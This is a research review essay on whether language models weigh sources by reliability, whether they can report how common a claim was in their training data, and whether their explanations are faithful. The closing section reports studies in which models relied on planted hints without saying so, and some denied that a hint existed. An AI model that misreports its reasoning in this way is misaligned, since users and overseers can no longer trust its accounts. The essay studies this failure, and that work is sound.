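A model may rate an outlet highly without accepting what it reports. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) came closer to testing whether models accept such reports. It defined trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on uncertain or controversial questions, and introduced FactCheckQA, a set of disputed statements with verdicts from such publishers. The paper notes that common sense is enough to settle the disputes in TruthfulQA, an earlier test of common misconceptions. But a model can agree with a fact-checker that a claim is false simply because most of its training text contradicts the claim, without giving the fact-checker any weight.

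To isolate a source's influence, researchers need to attach comparable claims to different sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, University of Michigan, July 2026) does this with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. It uses 132 real news sites, 22 for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity. A model first answers a numerical question, such as what Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio was in 1984. The researchers then multiply the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, tell the model that one of the sites gave this figure, and ask it to answer again.

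The size of the update is the distance between the model's answers before and after it is given an outlet's figure. Source discernment is the rank correlation between update size and the outlet's reliability. In an invented example, two models first answer 100 and are then told that an outlet gives the figure as 200. The table shows how much each model would change its answer for each of four outlets.

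| Outlet | Reliability | Popularity | Model A moves by | Model B moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 2nd | 80 | 60 |
| Q | 0.80 | 4th | 60 | 20 |
| R | 0.50 | 1st | 40 | 80 |
| S | 0.20 | 3rd | 20 | 40 |

With n outlets and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [n(n² − 1)].

Model A moves furthest for the most reliable outlet and least for the least reliable, so every rank difference is zero and its source discernment is 1. For Model B, the rank differences are 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Model B responds to sources, but its updates follow their popularity exactly.

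Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, the models' actual updates had a correlation of 0.03 with reliability and 0.07 with popularity. The models relied on popularity about twice as much, but it still accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in how the updates ranked. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learned to use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness.

The table gives results for five of the models. Truth discernment is the correlation between the size of an update and how much closer the new claim was to the truth than the model's first answer.

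| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

The other eight were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. None of the 13 scored above 0.06 on source discernment. Newer and larger models were generally better at recognising a helpful claim, but not at using the source. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did score about 0.02 to 0.03 higher on source discernment than their mini versions, but GPT-5 lost most of that gain. The researchers suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge a claim, whereas judging a source requires knowledge about particular outlets that training may not provide.

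These correlations probably understate how much the source matters. They pool questions whose answers differ greatly in size, so a small adjustment to an estimate of a country's population counts as a larger update than a complete revision of a ratio. The models also kept their first answer in about 48% of trials, often because it was correct, and those trials can't show a preference between sources.

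Another measure in the study avoids the problem of scale by comparing outlets that gave the same figure for the same question. The more reliable outlet produced the larger update only 51% or 52% of the time, with ties counted as half. So the models were only very weakly sensitive to reliability on this measure too.

### Knowing a rating and using it

A model could fail this test because it misjudges the outlets or because it doesn't apply its judgement. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate the outlet's reliability before answering again. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the reference ratings, not far from the 0.50 in Yang and Menczer's study. The models' updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the reference ratings.

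The paper concludes that both failures occur, which seems right. But 0.46 is weak evidence of how models behave by default. It mainly measures how well they follow an instruction to use their ratings, because the same prompt tells them to update significantly for highly reliable sources and minimally for less reliable ones.

It may also overstate how much they use their knowledge of the outlet. If an outlet affected the update only through a stable rating of its reliability, the correlation between updates and the reference ratings would be roughly

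0.41 × 0.46 ≈ 0.19.

The actual figure is less than half of that. One possible reason is that the models rated each outlet after seeing its claim. An absurd number in the claim could then have lowered both the rating and the update, so the two would agree even without any information about the outlet. Asking for the ratings in a separate conversation would remove this problem.

Another objection is that the basic prompt is hearsay. A user who writes that Reuters gave a certain figure may have misremembered or invented it, so a model might reasonably discount every claim, whichever outlet the user names.

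Ashkinaze and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. In one version, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the outlet gave the figure. In another, they presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, with no significant change from the original wording. Hearsay is therefore unlikely to explain the result for these two models. But both are small and neither ran a real search, so the objection could still hold for larger models that find the page themselves.

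### Fan fiction in a factual summary

*The SMeL Test* gives models whole documents instead of a single reported figure. Its creators, Gustaf Ahdritz and Anat Kleiman, had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan. In one example, an agency's budget is $11 billion in the encyclopaedia entry and $9.5 billion in a piece of fan fiction. Each document carries a suitable web address, and the prompt tells the model to discard less trustworthy sources.

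The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, and the model should reply that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give different answers, and the model should give the reliable one's.
- **Filtering a summary.** The model writes a factual summary with access to both kinds of document, and should leave out anything that comes only from the unreliable one.

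The table shows error rates when the unreliable source was 4chan. In the last two columns, the reliable source was Britannica.

| Model | Ignoring a dubious source | Resolving a contradiction | Filtering a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Claude 3.7, without reasoning | 97.3% | 7.3% | 57.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
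| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They did much better than the other models when two documents contradicted each other. When the unreliable source was Reddit, which all the models trusted more than the other unreliable sources, o3 and o4-mini were wrong 1.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-4o and 40.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested o3-mini, which performed similarly to o3 on contradictions, and smaller Llama and Gemma models, which did about as well as the larger ones in their families.

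The reasoning models' advantage was less general than Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest. When 4chan was the only source, o3 and o4-mini repeated its claim about as often as GPT-4o did, and o3 included 4chan's material in its summaries twice as often. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better on all three tasks in this comparison.

A model that repeats a claim from 4chan when it has no other source may still weigh sources when it has a choice. GPT-4o repeated 4chan's answer almost every time when 4chan was the only source, but chose Britannica's about 90% of the time when the two disagreed. The task with only a dubious source therefore partly tests whether a model will decline to answer. The task with conflicting sources is better evidence of whether a model weighs them by reliability, although the order of the documents also affected some models. Llama 3.3 70B tended to be more accurate when the reliable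 document came first, and GPT-4o when it came last.

Every model could identify the better sources when asked directly, so most of these errors occurred even though the model could recognise the weaker source. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a document was fan fiction and should be treated with caution. It then drafted a sentence about grants that only the fan fiction supported, and its final summary named the fictional "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

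Another of Ahdritz and Kleiman's examples is less convincing. They took 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini often replied that it didn't know. When asked to explain, it answered that Reuters was more trustworthy but that the documents conflicted. The researchers count this as a failure to use its judgement, although someone can trust Reuters more and still be unsure about the shirt. Gemini's 24% error rate on these pairs includes the roughly 22% of cases where it declined to answer, so it rarely gave the unreliable site's answer.

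Models may also react differently to invented documents than to real ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that some models suspected the information was fictional.

### Why invented sources had a larger effect

In the birthday test, Schuster and colleagues found that models clearly preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals, but Learn2Discern found almost no preference for reliable outlets over unreliable ones. Several differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

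The birthday test mainly compares types of source, so it only requires recognising that a civil registry is an official body and that @AthleticRecess3286 is a social media user. All the sources in Learn2Discern are news sites, so it requires information about each site's reputation. When Schuster and colleagues compared newspapers, they found that models favoured those with a larger circulation. In both studies, then, popularity has some influence within a single type of source.

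The birthday test also has the model choose between two invented facts shown side by side. In Learn2Discern, the model sees one outlet at a time and must decide whether to abandon an answer it has already given. If it has learned the right answer, it should keep that answer regardless of the outlet.

How the researchers record the answers may matter just as much. Suppose a model gives its original figure a probability of 70% and the outlet's figure 30%. If a trusted name raises the outlet's figure to 45%, Schuster and colleagues' method would record a 15-point shift. But a program that always picks the most likely answer would still give the original figure, so Learn2Discern would record no update.

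An experiment with real outlets suggests that the format is at least part of the explanation. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), models chose between news articles with the outlets' names either hidden or shown. Showing the names changed which articles they chose, so models can respond to the names of real outlets when they have to choose between articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, though smaller models showed weaker preferences. But these preferences followed political leaning as well as reputation, so they don't show that the models were choosing by reliability.

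A more direct comparison would use Learn2Discern's 132 outlets in the birthday test. If the models still showed no preference for the reliable outlets, the type of source would be the more likely explanation. If they showed a clear preference, the format would probably explain the difference.

### When the prompt states the reliability

Some newer experiments put the source's record in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to know an outlet's reputation. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters could tell which of two observers had the better record but barely used that judgement. The models identified the better observer 99% to 100% of the time, yet swapping the observers' records changed the models' choices by at most 4 percentage points. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect was only 0.7 points even in cases where it had correctly identified the better observer.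 GPT-6 Sol, however, followed the better record every time.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and stated how often its source was correct. When the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, a Gemma model's rate of adopting the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, and a Claude model's rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate changed little, and Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated reliability at similar rates. A larger increase isn't necessarily better, since a model that is sure of the right answer has good reason to reject a different one even from a source that is usually correct.

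Very unreliable sources provide a clearer test. Suppose a question has four options, and a source is right with probability r and otherwise equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, its advice should change the log-odds of the recommended answer by

ln[3r / (1 − r)].

This is 3.3 for a source that is right 90% of the time and zero for one that is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It falls to −1.8 at 5% and −3.5 at 1%, so advice from a source that is nearly always wrong should make the recommended answer much less likely.

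*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that a Gemma and a Qwen model shifted towards the recommended answer even when the prompt described the source as 25% or 0% reliable. Both also shifted further towards it at 1% than at 5%, the opposite of what Bayes' rule prescribes. Merely mentioning an answer seems to make these models more likely to choose it, regardless of the source's stated reliability.

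None of these three studies tests whether newer models do better with real outlets. GPT-6 Sol might use a stated record perfectly but still be poor at judging which of two obscure newspapers is more accurate.

### Who decides which outlets are reliable?

Learn2Discern and Yang and Menczer's study both use reference ratings that Lin and colleagues compiled in 2023. These cover 11,520 websites and combine six sets of ratings, from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media, the Iffy index of unreliable sources, and two lists by fact-checkers and researchers. The combined score is the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the ratings that captures the most variation. The six sets agree well, so the combined score depends less on any one organisation's mistakes, though organisations with the same standards may miss the same problems.

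The ratings don't directly measure how often an outlet's claims are correct. NewsGuard, for example, also considers whether an outlet discloses its owners and corrects its errors, practices that are signs of authority rather than a record of accuracy.

The general public may not apply the same standards. Loru and colleagues had 50 people evaluate Italian-language outlets by choosing criteria and reading each outlet's homepage and up to two articles. For the 27 outlets that could be compared with a model, their verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's. The participants paid more attention to writing style and emotional language, while a Gemini model following the same procedure gave more weight to transparency about ownership.

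Political bias is especially hard to measure with such ratings. Yang and Menczer found that seven of their nine models favoured left-leaning American outlets, relative to the experts' scores. Loru and colleagues found that models misclassified reliable outlets as unreliable more often when the outlets leaned right. They suggest that models may have learned to associate right-wing language with misinformation because the two often appeared together in the training data.

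*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) examined how models respond when users say they intend to read or promote a news source, and it reached a different conclusion. After accounting for trustworthiness, it found that the outlet's ideology had almost no effect in most models. All three studies depend on someone's ratings of trustworthiness, so an error in those ratings could make a model look politically biased or hide a real bias. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, by Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, compares three models' ratings of 47 outlets with expert ratings and the views of different political camps. This can show whose view of credibility a model's ratings match without treating any single view as correct.

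The ratings also don't account for differences between subjects. Ashkinaze and colleagues limited their test to news sites because these cover many topics, but an outlet's record on politics may be a poor guide to its accuracy on Angolan schools in 1984. It might be reasonable for a model to ignore the outlet's general reputation on such a question.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* avoids this difficulty by giving invented informants a known record and varying the subject of the claim. For real outlets, a better reference would be the number of their checkable claims that were correct on each subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that no such data exists at the necessary scale.

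## Can a model report how common a claim was in its training data?

A chatbot asked why it gave the year 1931 for the Ellery Bridge may reply that most sources agree on it. The user can check the pages if the chatbot has just searched the web, but if the answer came from its weights, the reply is a statement about its training data. Training makes many small changes to the weights without keeping a tally of claims. A model that could recover a rough count from those changes could tell users whether a claim was merely common, which would help them judge the answer.

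### Four possible bases for an estimate

A model might remember individual documents and count them. This idea has some support, because models can recite passages they have seen many times, but recitation is weak evidence that even one copy was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that a model could complete some passages word for word even though its training data contained no exact copy of them.

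A model asked how common a claim was in its training data might answer based on how probable it finds the claim. It would then underestimate how common well-known myths are. A model that firmly rejects the idea that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon should still report that the claim is very common. The model could just as easily overestimate how common a claim was. It can be sure that 4,817 plus 2,306 is 7,123 even if nobody has ever written that sum down, and models also learn some facts that they have seen only a few times.

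General knowledge of what people discuss would often give a better estimate of how common a claim was. A librarian who had never seen the training data could guess that it mentions the Great Wall more often than the Ellery Bridge. Chan and colleagues found that larger countries tend to appear more often in OLMo-2's training text, so a model could use a country's size to estimate how often it is mentioned. This method fails where the training data differs from public conversation. For example, the developers of the Common Pile repeated Wikipedia but left out most of their patent text, which nobody could infer from what people talk about.

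Finally, repetition might leave a trace in the network that is distinct from confidence, and the model might use that trace when it answers. The answer would be a report on the model's own training only if it came from such a trace or from memory of documents. An estimate from general knowledge could be accurate, but another model could make it equally well.

### Counting a claim in the training text

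Outsiders can check a model's estimate of how common a claim was only if the model's training data is published. The public search tool infini-gram covers the main pretraining text of OLMo-2 and Pythia, and takes about thirty milliseconds to count exactly how many times a string of words appears.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, explains that these exact counts are minimums, because the search misses copies that differ by even a curly quotation mark or a line break. A search for a 140-word paragraph from a famous novel typically returns zero, even though the collection contains many copies of the book. A broken connection also returns nothing, so Nik Khah starts each batch of searches with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* and rejects the batch if the search doesn't find them.

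Claims are harder to count than sentences, because "the bridge opened in 1931" and "traffic has crossed it since 1931" make the same claim in different words. Even when counting sentences that mention both halves of a fact, researchers have to allow for different names. Christoph and colleagues accept any usual name, so "Boeing" counts as Boeing Commercial Airplanes. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an entity's mentions under all its names and under each name separately, because an entity may appear often in the training data even if one of its names is rare.

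In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) count how often two terms appear in the same stretch of text that the model processed at once. Counting across whole documents gives slightly higher figures, because training often splits long documents. Their program took about a day on 900 processors to search about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms.

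None of these methods can distinguish a page that repeats the Great Wall myth from one that debunks it. For a widely rejected claim, debunkings may make up much of the count, so someone would have to read a sample of the matches to estimate how many assert the claim.

### Reading frequency from inside the network

Merullo and colleagues found that a network does hold some information about frequency. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it represents Miles Davis at a middle layer as a list of numbers s, and the coming answer, "trumpet", at the last layer as another list o. The computation in between is complicated, but for some relations a simple formula comes close:

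o ≈ Ws + b.

W is a grid of numbers and b is a list of numbers, and both are the same for every musician. The researchers calculated them from eight examples of each relation. They then measured how often the formula gave the same answer as the model, and how often they could use it to change the answer, for instance to make the model output "guitar" for Miles Davis.

The formula worked better for relations whose two halves often appeared together in training. The average number of joint appearances correlated at 0.82 with success at changing the answer. The success rate consistently exceeded 90% once that average passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B, regardless of how early in training a relation reached the threshold.

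The researchers then used relations with known counts to train a separate statistical program to predict how often a term had appeared from how well the formula worked. On relations the program hadn't seen, its prediction for the answer term, such as "The Beatles", was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Predictions based on the model's accuracy and the probability it gave the right answer were only slightly better than guessing the average. The network therefore contained information about frequency that its confidence did not reveal.

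For pairs of terms, such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles" together, the program barely beat guessing the average. Merullo and colleagues point out that this guess is hard to beat because most pair counts lie close to the average, and that their program may miss the exceptions. The result for pairs matters more for claims than the result for single terms. "The Beatles" appears in text about thousands of subjects, while the number of times it appears with "John Lennon" is much closer to the number of times a document states that Lennon was in the band.

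The method also transferred between models, though better from OLMo to GPT-J than the reverse. A program fitted to OLMo predicted the counts of single terms in GPT-J's training data within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for guessing the average. In the other direction, the figures were 49% and 41%.

The program estimated that "Princess Diana" had appeared 5,826 times in GPT-J's training data based on the model's handling of Prince William's mother, but only 131 times based on its handling of Prince Harry's mother. The true count was 27,094. A stored count for "Princess Diana" should have given the same estimate both times, so the program was probably picking up a side effect of frequency.

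Outside analysts made all of these estimates, using the network's internal activity and the true counts for many other terms. The model itself never produced an estimate, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could have.

### A faint trace of each sentence

Nik Khah looked for signs in a model's predictions of how often individual sentences appeared in its training data. Because some sentences are easy for any model to predict, Nik Khah gave the same sentence to an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model of similar size. The two model families were trained on different collections, so a sentence from *Moby Dick* might appear about a hundred times in one and ten times in the other. If repetition leaves a trace, the model trained on more copies of the sentence should predict it more easily.

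Across 747 sentences from six novels, the correlation was only −0.08 for the two models with about seven billion parameters, where −1 would be perfect. For the pair with 12 and 13 billion, it was −0.07, which could be due to chance. These figures compare each sentence only with others from the same book. Comparing whole books gave −0.94 for the smaller pair, but that rests on six books, and one model family may simply do better on Melville's style.

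Famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, were much easier for the models than slightly altered versions. But such lines are common in both collections, so the comparison can't show whether a model has seen a line often or benefits from the line's fame in some other way.

Nik Khah's result makes it less likely that a model could recall whether it had seen an ordinary statement ten times or a hundred. But it doesn't rule out a stronger trace for claims, because Nik Khah measured exposure to exact wording. A claim that appears in a thousand different wordings may affect the network more than one sentence copied a hundred times. Nik Khah also used only the model's predictions, whereas Merullo and colleagues found their signal in internal activity.

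### Chatbots can rank words but struggle to list them

The most direct tests of reported frequency concern words. In *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, Davies (2025) compared frequency estimates from GPT-4o and Gemini with word frequencies in two large collections of English, one balanced across genres and one taken from web pages. Each model ranked five sets of five adjectives by frequency, including a set with "scanty", "silent", "similar", "sticky" and "strenuous". GPT-4o ranked all five sets correctly, and Gemini made a single swap.

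A harder test used 25 adjectives ranked near 10,000th, 20,000th, 30,000th, 40,000th or 50,000th in a frequency list. The chatbots had to sort them into these five levels, with five words in each. GPT-4o was off by 0.72 levels on average and Gemini by 1.04, while 1.6 would be expected from random assignment.

The models did much worse when they had to produce the words themselves. When asked for adjectives near particular places in the list, GPT-4o missed by about 18,800 places on average and Gemini by about 16,100. For example, GPT-4o gave "volatile" as a word near the 50,000th place, but it is 7,828th.

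Phrases gave a similar result. Asked for the most common nouns after "dark", GPT-4o suggested "night", "sky", "room", "shadow" and "cloud". None was in the top five in either collection, where "side" came first. But when *Corpora and AI / LLMs* gave the chatbots a mixture of their own suggestions and the real top phrases, they usually ranked the real ones higher. GPT-4o may have suggested "night" because a dark night is a typical example of darkness, even though people write "dark side" more often. A chatbot asked to name the most common view may likewise name a typical one, so a test should give it specific claims to compare.

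These results don't show that the chatbots have access to their training history. Davies compared the estimates with collections of text other than the training data, and any good speaker of English knows that "similar" is more common than "scanty". Word-frequency lists are also available online, so the models may have learned some of the answers directly. *Moving beyond word frequency based on tally counting* (Brysbaert, Martinez and Reviriego Vasallo, 2024) found that model estimates of word familiarity correlated strongly with human ratings. Those ratings measure people's experience of words, so matching them doesn't show that a model can report how often a word appeared in its own training data.

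*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether models can report how common a claim was. It asked six models who had directed a film, who had performed a song or where a basketball player was born. The models also estimated how popular the people and things in the question and answer were, and how strongly they were connected. When the researchers used the probability a model assigned to its answer to predict whether that answer was correct, they were right 77.1% of the time. Adding the model's own popularity estimates raised this to 79.0%, while adding figures from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikidata raised it to 83.7%.

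The models' estimates contained a little information that their confidence didn't, but much less than outside figures did. The researchers tested how well the estimates predicted correct answers, not how closely they matched the training data. They had no access to that data and used Wikipedia as a substitute.

They also found that when ChatGPT named the wrong performer for a song, it was more confident if Wikipedia articles often mentioned the song and that performer together. The correlation was 0.66 after controlling for how popular each was separately. On such questions, a model that only reported its confidence would therefore seem to remember frequency fairly accurately. This would not work for basketball players' birthplaces, where the correlation was close to zero.

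Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for claims, in which researchers ask a model how often a claim appears in its training data and check its estimate against that data. For now, a chatbot's statement that most of its training sources agree has no tested basis.

### Does a model know anything special about itself?

A person can usually tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies the idea to language models. A model's self-report shows privileged access only if it depends on internal information that an outside observer doesn't have. The paper describes an earlier test in which models reported their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. A second model could infer the setting just as accurately from the same prompt and output, so the self-reports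 didn't show privileged access.

The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder and colleagues. They trained a model to predict features of its own replies to imaginary prompts, such as the second character it would write. It was more accurate than a different model trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. But the advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether a hint in the prompt would influence a model's answer, and the training didn't clearly improve other kinds of self-knowledge. The models also failed to predict some properties of longer replies, perhaps because they predicted by briefly simulating the reply.

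Two models may also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with introspection, since a model naturally resembles itself more than it resembles a stranger. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For each pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, they calculated the model's actual preference,

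log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

and compared it with the model's answer when they asked which was the better English sentence. If models could introspect, each model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, such as one that differed only in its random starting weights.

The models answered most grammar questions correctly, so they could follow the task. But the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and after accounting for similarity between models, its answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. A second experiment, which asked which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result. This makes it less likely that a model can report how common a claim was in its training data, because its answers showed no special access even to next-word probabilities,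 which it computes every time it writes.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) mentions work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. This resembles reporting on training, since nobody had taught the models that description. But Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining may already have linked such behaviour with the words people use for it. For example, a model trained to write insecure code could describe its code as insecure because such code and the word "insecure" often appear together.

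*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-8B. After being trained to start its replies to certain prompts with particular words, the model could predict its first word when asked, although that question was not in its training. It may have repeated the word it had learned to associate with the prompt, which would not require self-knowledge.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey tested introspection by adding the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and seeing how its self-reports changed. Lindsey concluded that current models have "at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best. Because the pattern was added artificially, the experiment is good evidence that a model's internal activity affects its self-reports, but it leaves unclear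 how much models introspect in ordinary use.

Newer models may do even better. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-5 reported on its own decision processes about as well as people do, which GPT-4o could not do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems fair.

Most of this research concerns what a model is doing or is about to do. How often a claim appeared in its training data is a fact about the past, which the model could report only if training had left a trace it could use. The closest precedent is the Llama model that could report when it had learned about an alias, but only after further training on that question.

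### Teaching a model to name its source

A model that could name the documents behind an answer might be able to count them. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model with 1.1 billion parameters to name its source documents. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from parts of surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained the model on all the documents, then trained it to answer questions about half of them and cite their identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

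When the model answered correctly, its top choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. This fell to 39.8% when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, so the model wasn't relying only on surnames. Both figures are far above chance, though the model could choose only from identifiers that existed.

The method worked only when the training text repeated the document's identifier after every sentence, or when the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. An identifier that appeared only once at the start of a document, where a web page's address usually goes, was of little use. Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer. The model also needed to see each document with its sentences in several orders.

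Even with clear labels in the training data, the model needed explicit training to name its sources. Each fact also appeared in only one document, apart from the reordered copies, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could find all forty blogs that give 1931 for the Ellery Bridge, which it would need to do to count them.

### A fair test, with invented numbers

To show that a model's reports of how common a claim was draw on its own training, researchers would have to compare them with a second model's guesses and with the first model's confidence. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Model A estimates how often its training data states each of six claims, and model B guesses the same counts for A's data.

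| Claim | True count | A's report | A's confidence in the claim | B's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 300,000 | 200,000 | 99% | 500,000 |
| A technical claim repeated in many patents | 60,000 | 8,000 | 90% | 300 |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | 20,000 | 30,000 | 1% | 50,000 |
| Hafnium is named after Copenhagen | 900 | 1,000 | 97% | 2,000 |
| The Ellery Bridge opened in 1931 | 40 | 50 | 60% | 20 |
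| A celebrity rumour that A's developers filtered out | 5 | 200 | 20% | 100,000 |

A's reports put four of the claims one place too high or too low. The rank correlation with the true counts is therefore

1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) ≈ 0.89.

It is 0.54 for A's confidence, which is furthest off on the Great Wall, and 0.26 for B's guesses, which are off on the patents and the rumour. In this example, A's reports contain information that A's confidence and B's guesses do not.

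Researchers need to test claims that are much more or less common in the training data than public discussion would suggest, such as the patent claim and the rumour. Without those two, A's reports and B's guesses would both put the remaining claims in exactly the right order, and researchers could not tell from the test whether A has any access to its own training.

A could also beat each alternative separately by combining confidence with general knowledge. A stricter test would use hundreds of claims to fit an equation such as

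log(count) = a + b × log(B's guess) + c × (A's confidence) + d × log(A's report),

and then check on new claims whether including A's report improves the predictions. An outsider's guess can be surprisingly hard to beat. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) notes that on several published tests of whether a document was in a model's training data, programs with no access to the model did better than methods that used it.

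Ideally, model B would have the same general knowledge as model A but would have been trained on text in which the claims appeared with different frequencies. Song and colleagues compared models with near-identical siblings, but a sibling trained on the same text would have seen each claim equally often. If both models had a real trace of frequency, B could estimate A's counts as well as A could, and the test would not detect the trace.

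OLMo-2 and Pythia allow a rough test of whether a model's reports follow the counts in its own training data, because the counts of Nik Khah's sentences in the two models' training data had a correlation of only 0.15. A cleaner design would train two copies of one model on the same invented claims, showing the first copy half of them 1,000 times and the rest ten times, with the counts reversed for the second. If each copy's reports followed its own counts, general knowledge couldn't explain the difference between them. Repetition would also raise a copy's confidence in a claim, so the researchers would have to compare claims to which the copy assigned equal probability.

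If models failed this test, developers might train them to report frequency, but would then have to check what the models had learned. Yax and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. On questions like those in training, the predictions followed the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they mostly followed how consistently a model gave the same answer. A model trained to report frequency on films and songs could likewise report its confidence instead of frequency on other subjects, and would then describe the Great Wall myth as rare.

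## What experiments would separate source-weighting from an invented justification?

Suppose a chatbot says that the Ellery Bridge opened in 1934 and, when a user asks why, replies that it trusted the county register over the travel blogs. That may be true, but its training text contains many examples of people justifying an answer by citing a reliable source, so it could have learned to give such a reply even if it reached the answer another way. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer. To check this, they need evidence of how the chatbot reached the answer besides the explanation itself.

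### People also misreport their reasons

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

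In another study, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and virtually all denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain such judgements with general theories about what usually causes what, and are right when the real cause is also obvious. "I trusted the register" is the obvious reason for answering 1934, so a model could give it whether or not it was the real one. They also note that people asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name can usually say only that it came to them. If training leaves no record of where a claim came from, that would be the accurate answer for a model too.

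### What models leave out

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues reported a similar failure in language models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the worked examples in the prompt always listed the correct answer first. The models picked up this pattern but generally gave other reasons for their choices.

In later experiments, researchers often planted a hint about the answer in the prompt. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where models used a hint while denying there was one.

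The rate also depends on which text researchers check. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints 99.3% of the time in its reasoning but 79.9% of the time in the answer a user would see. Most of the other models were less consistent. These figures come from a keyword search, so they are approximate.

Models' explanations can also omit an influence that experimenters didn't introduce. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions about two places, with different reasoning each time, and never mentioned that the order of the places had affected their reasoning.

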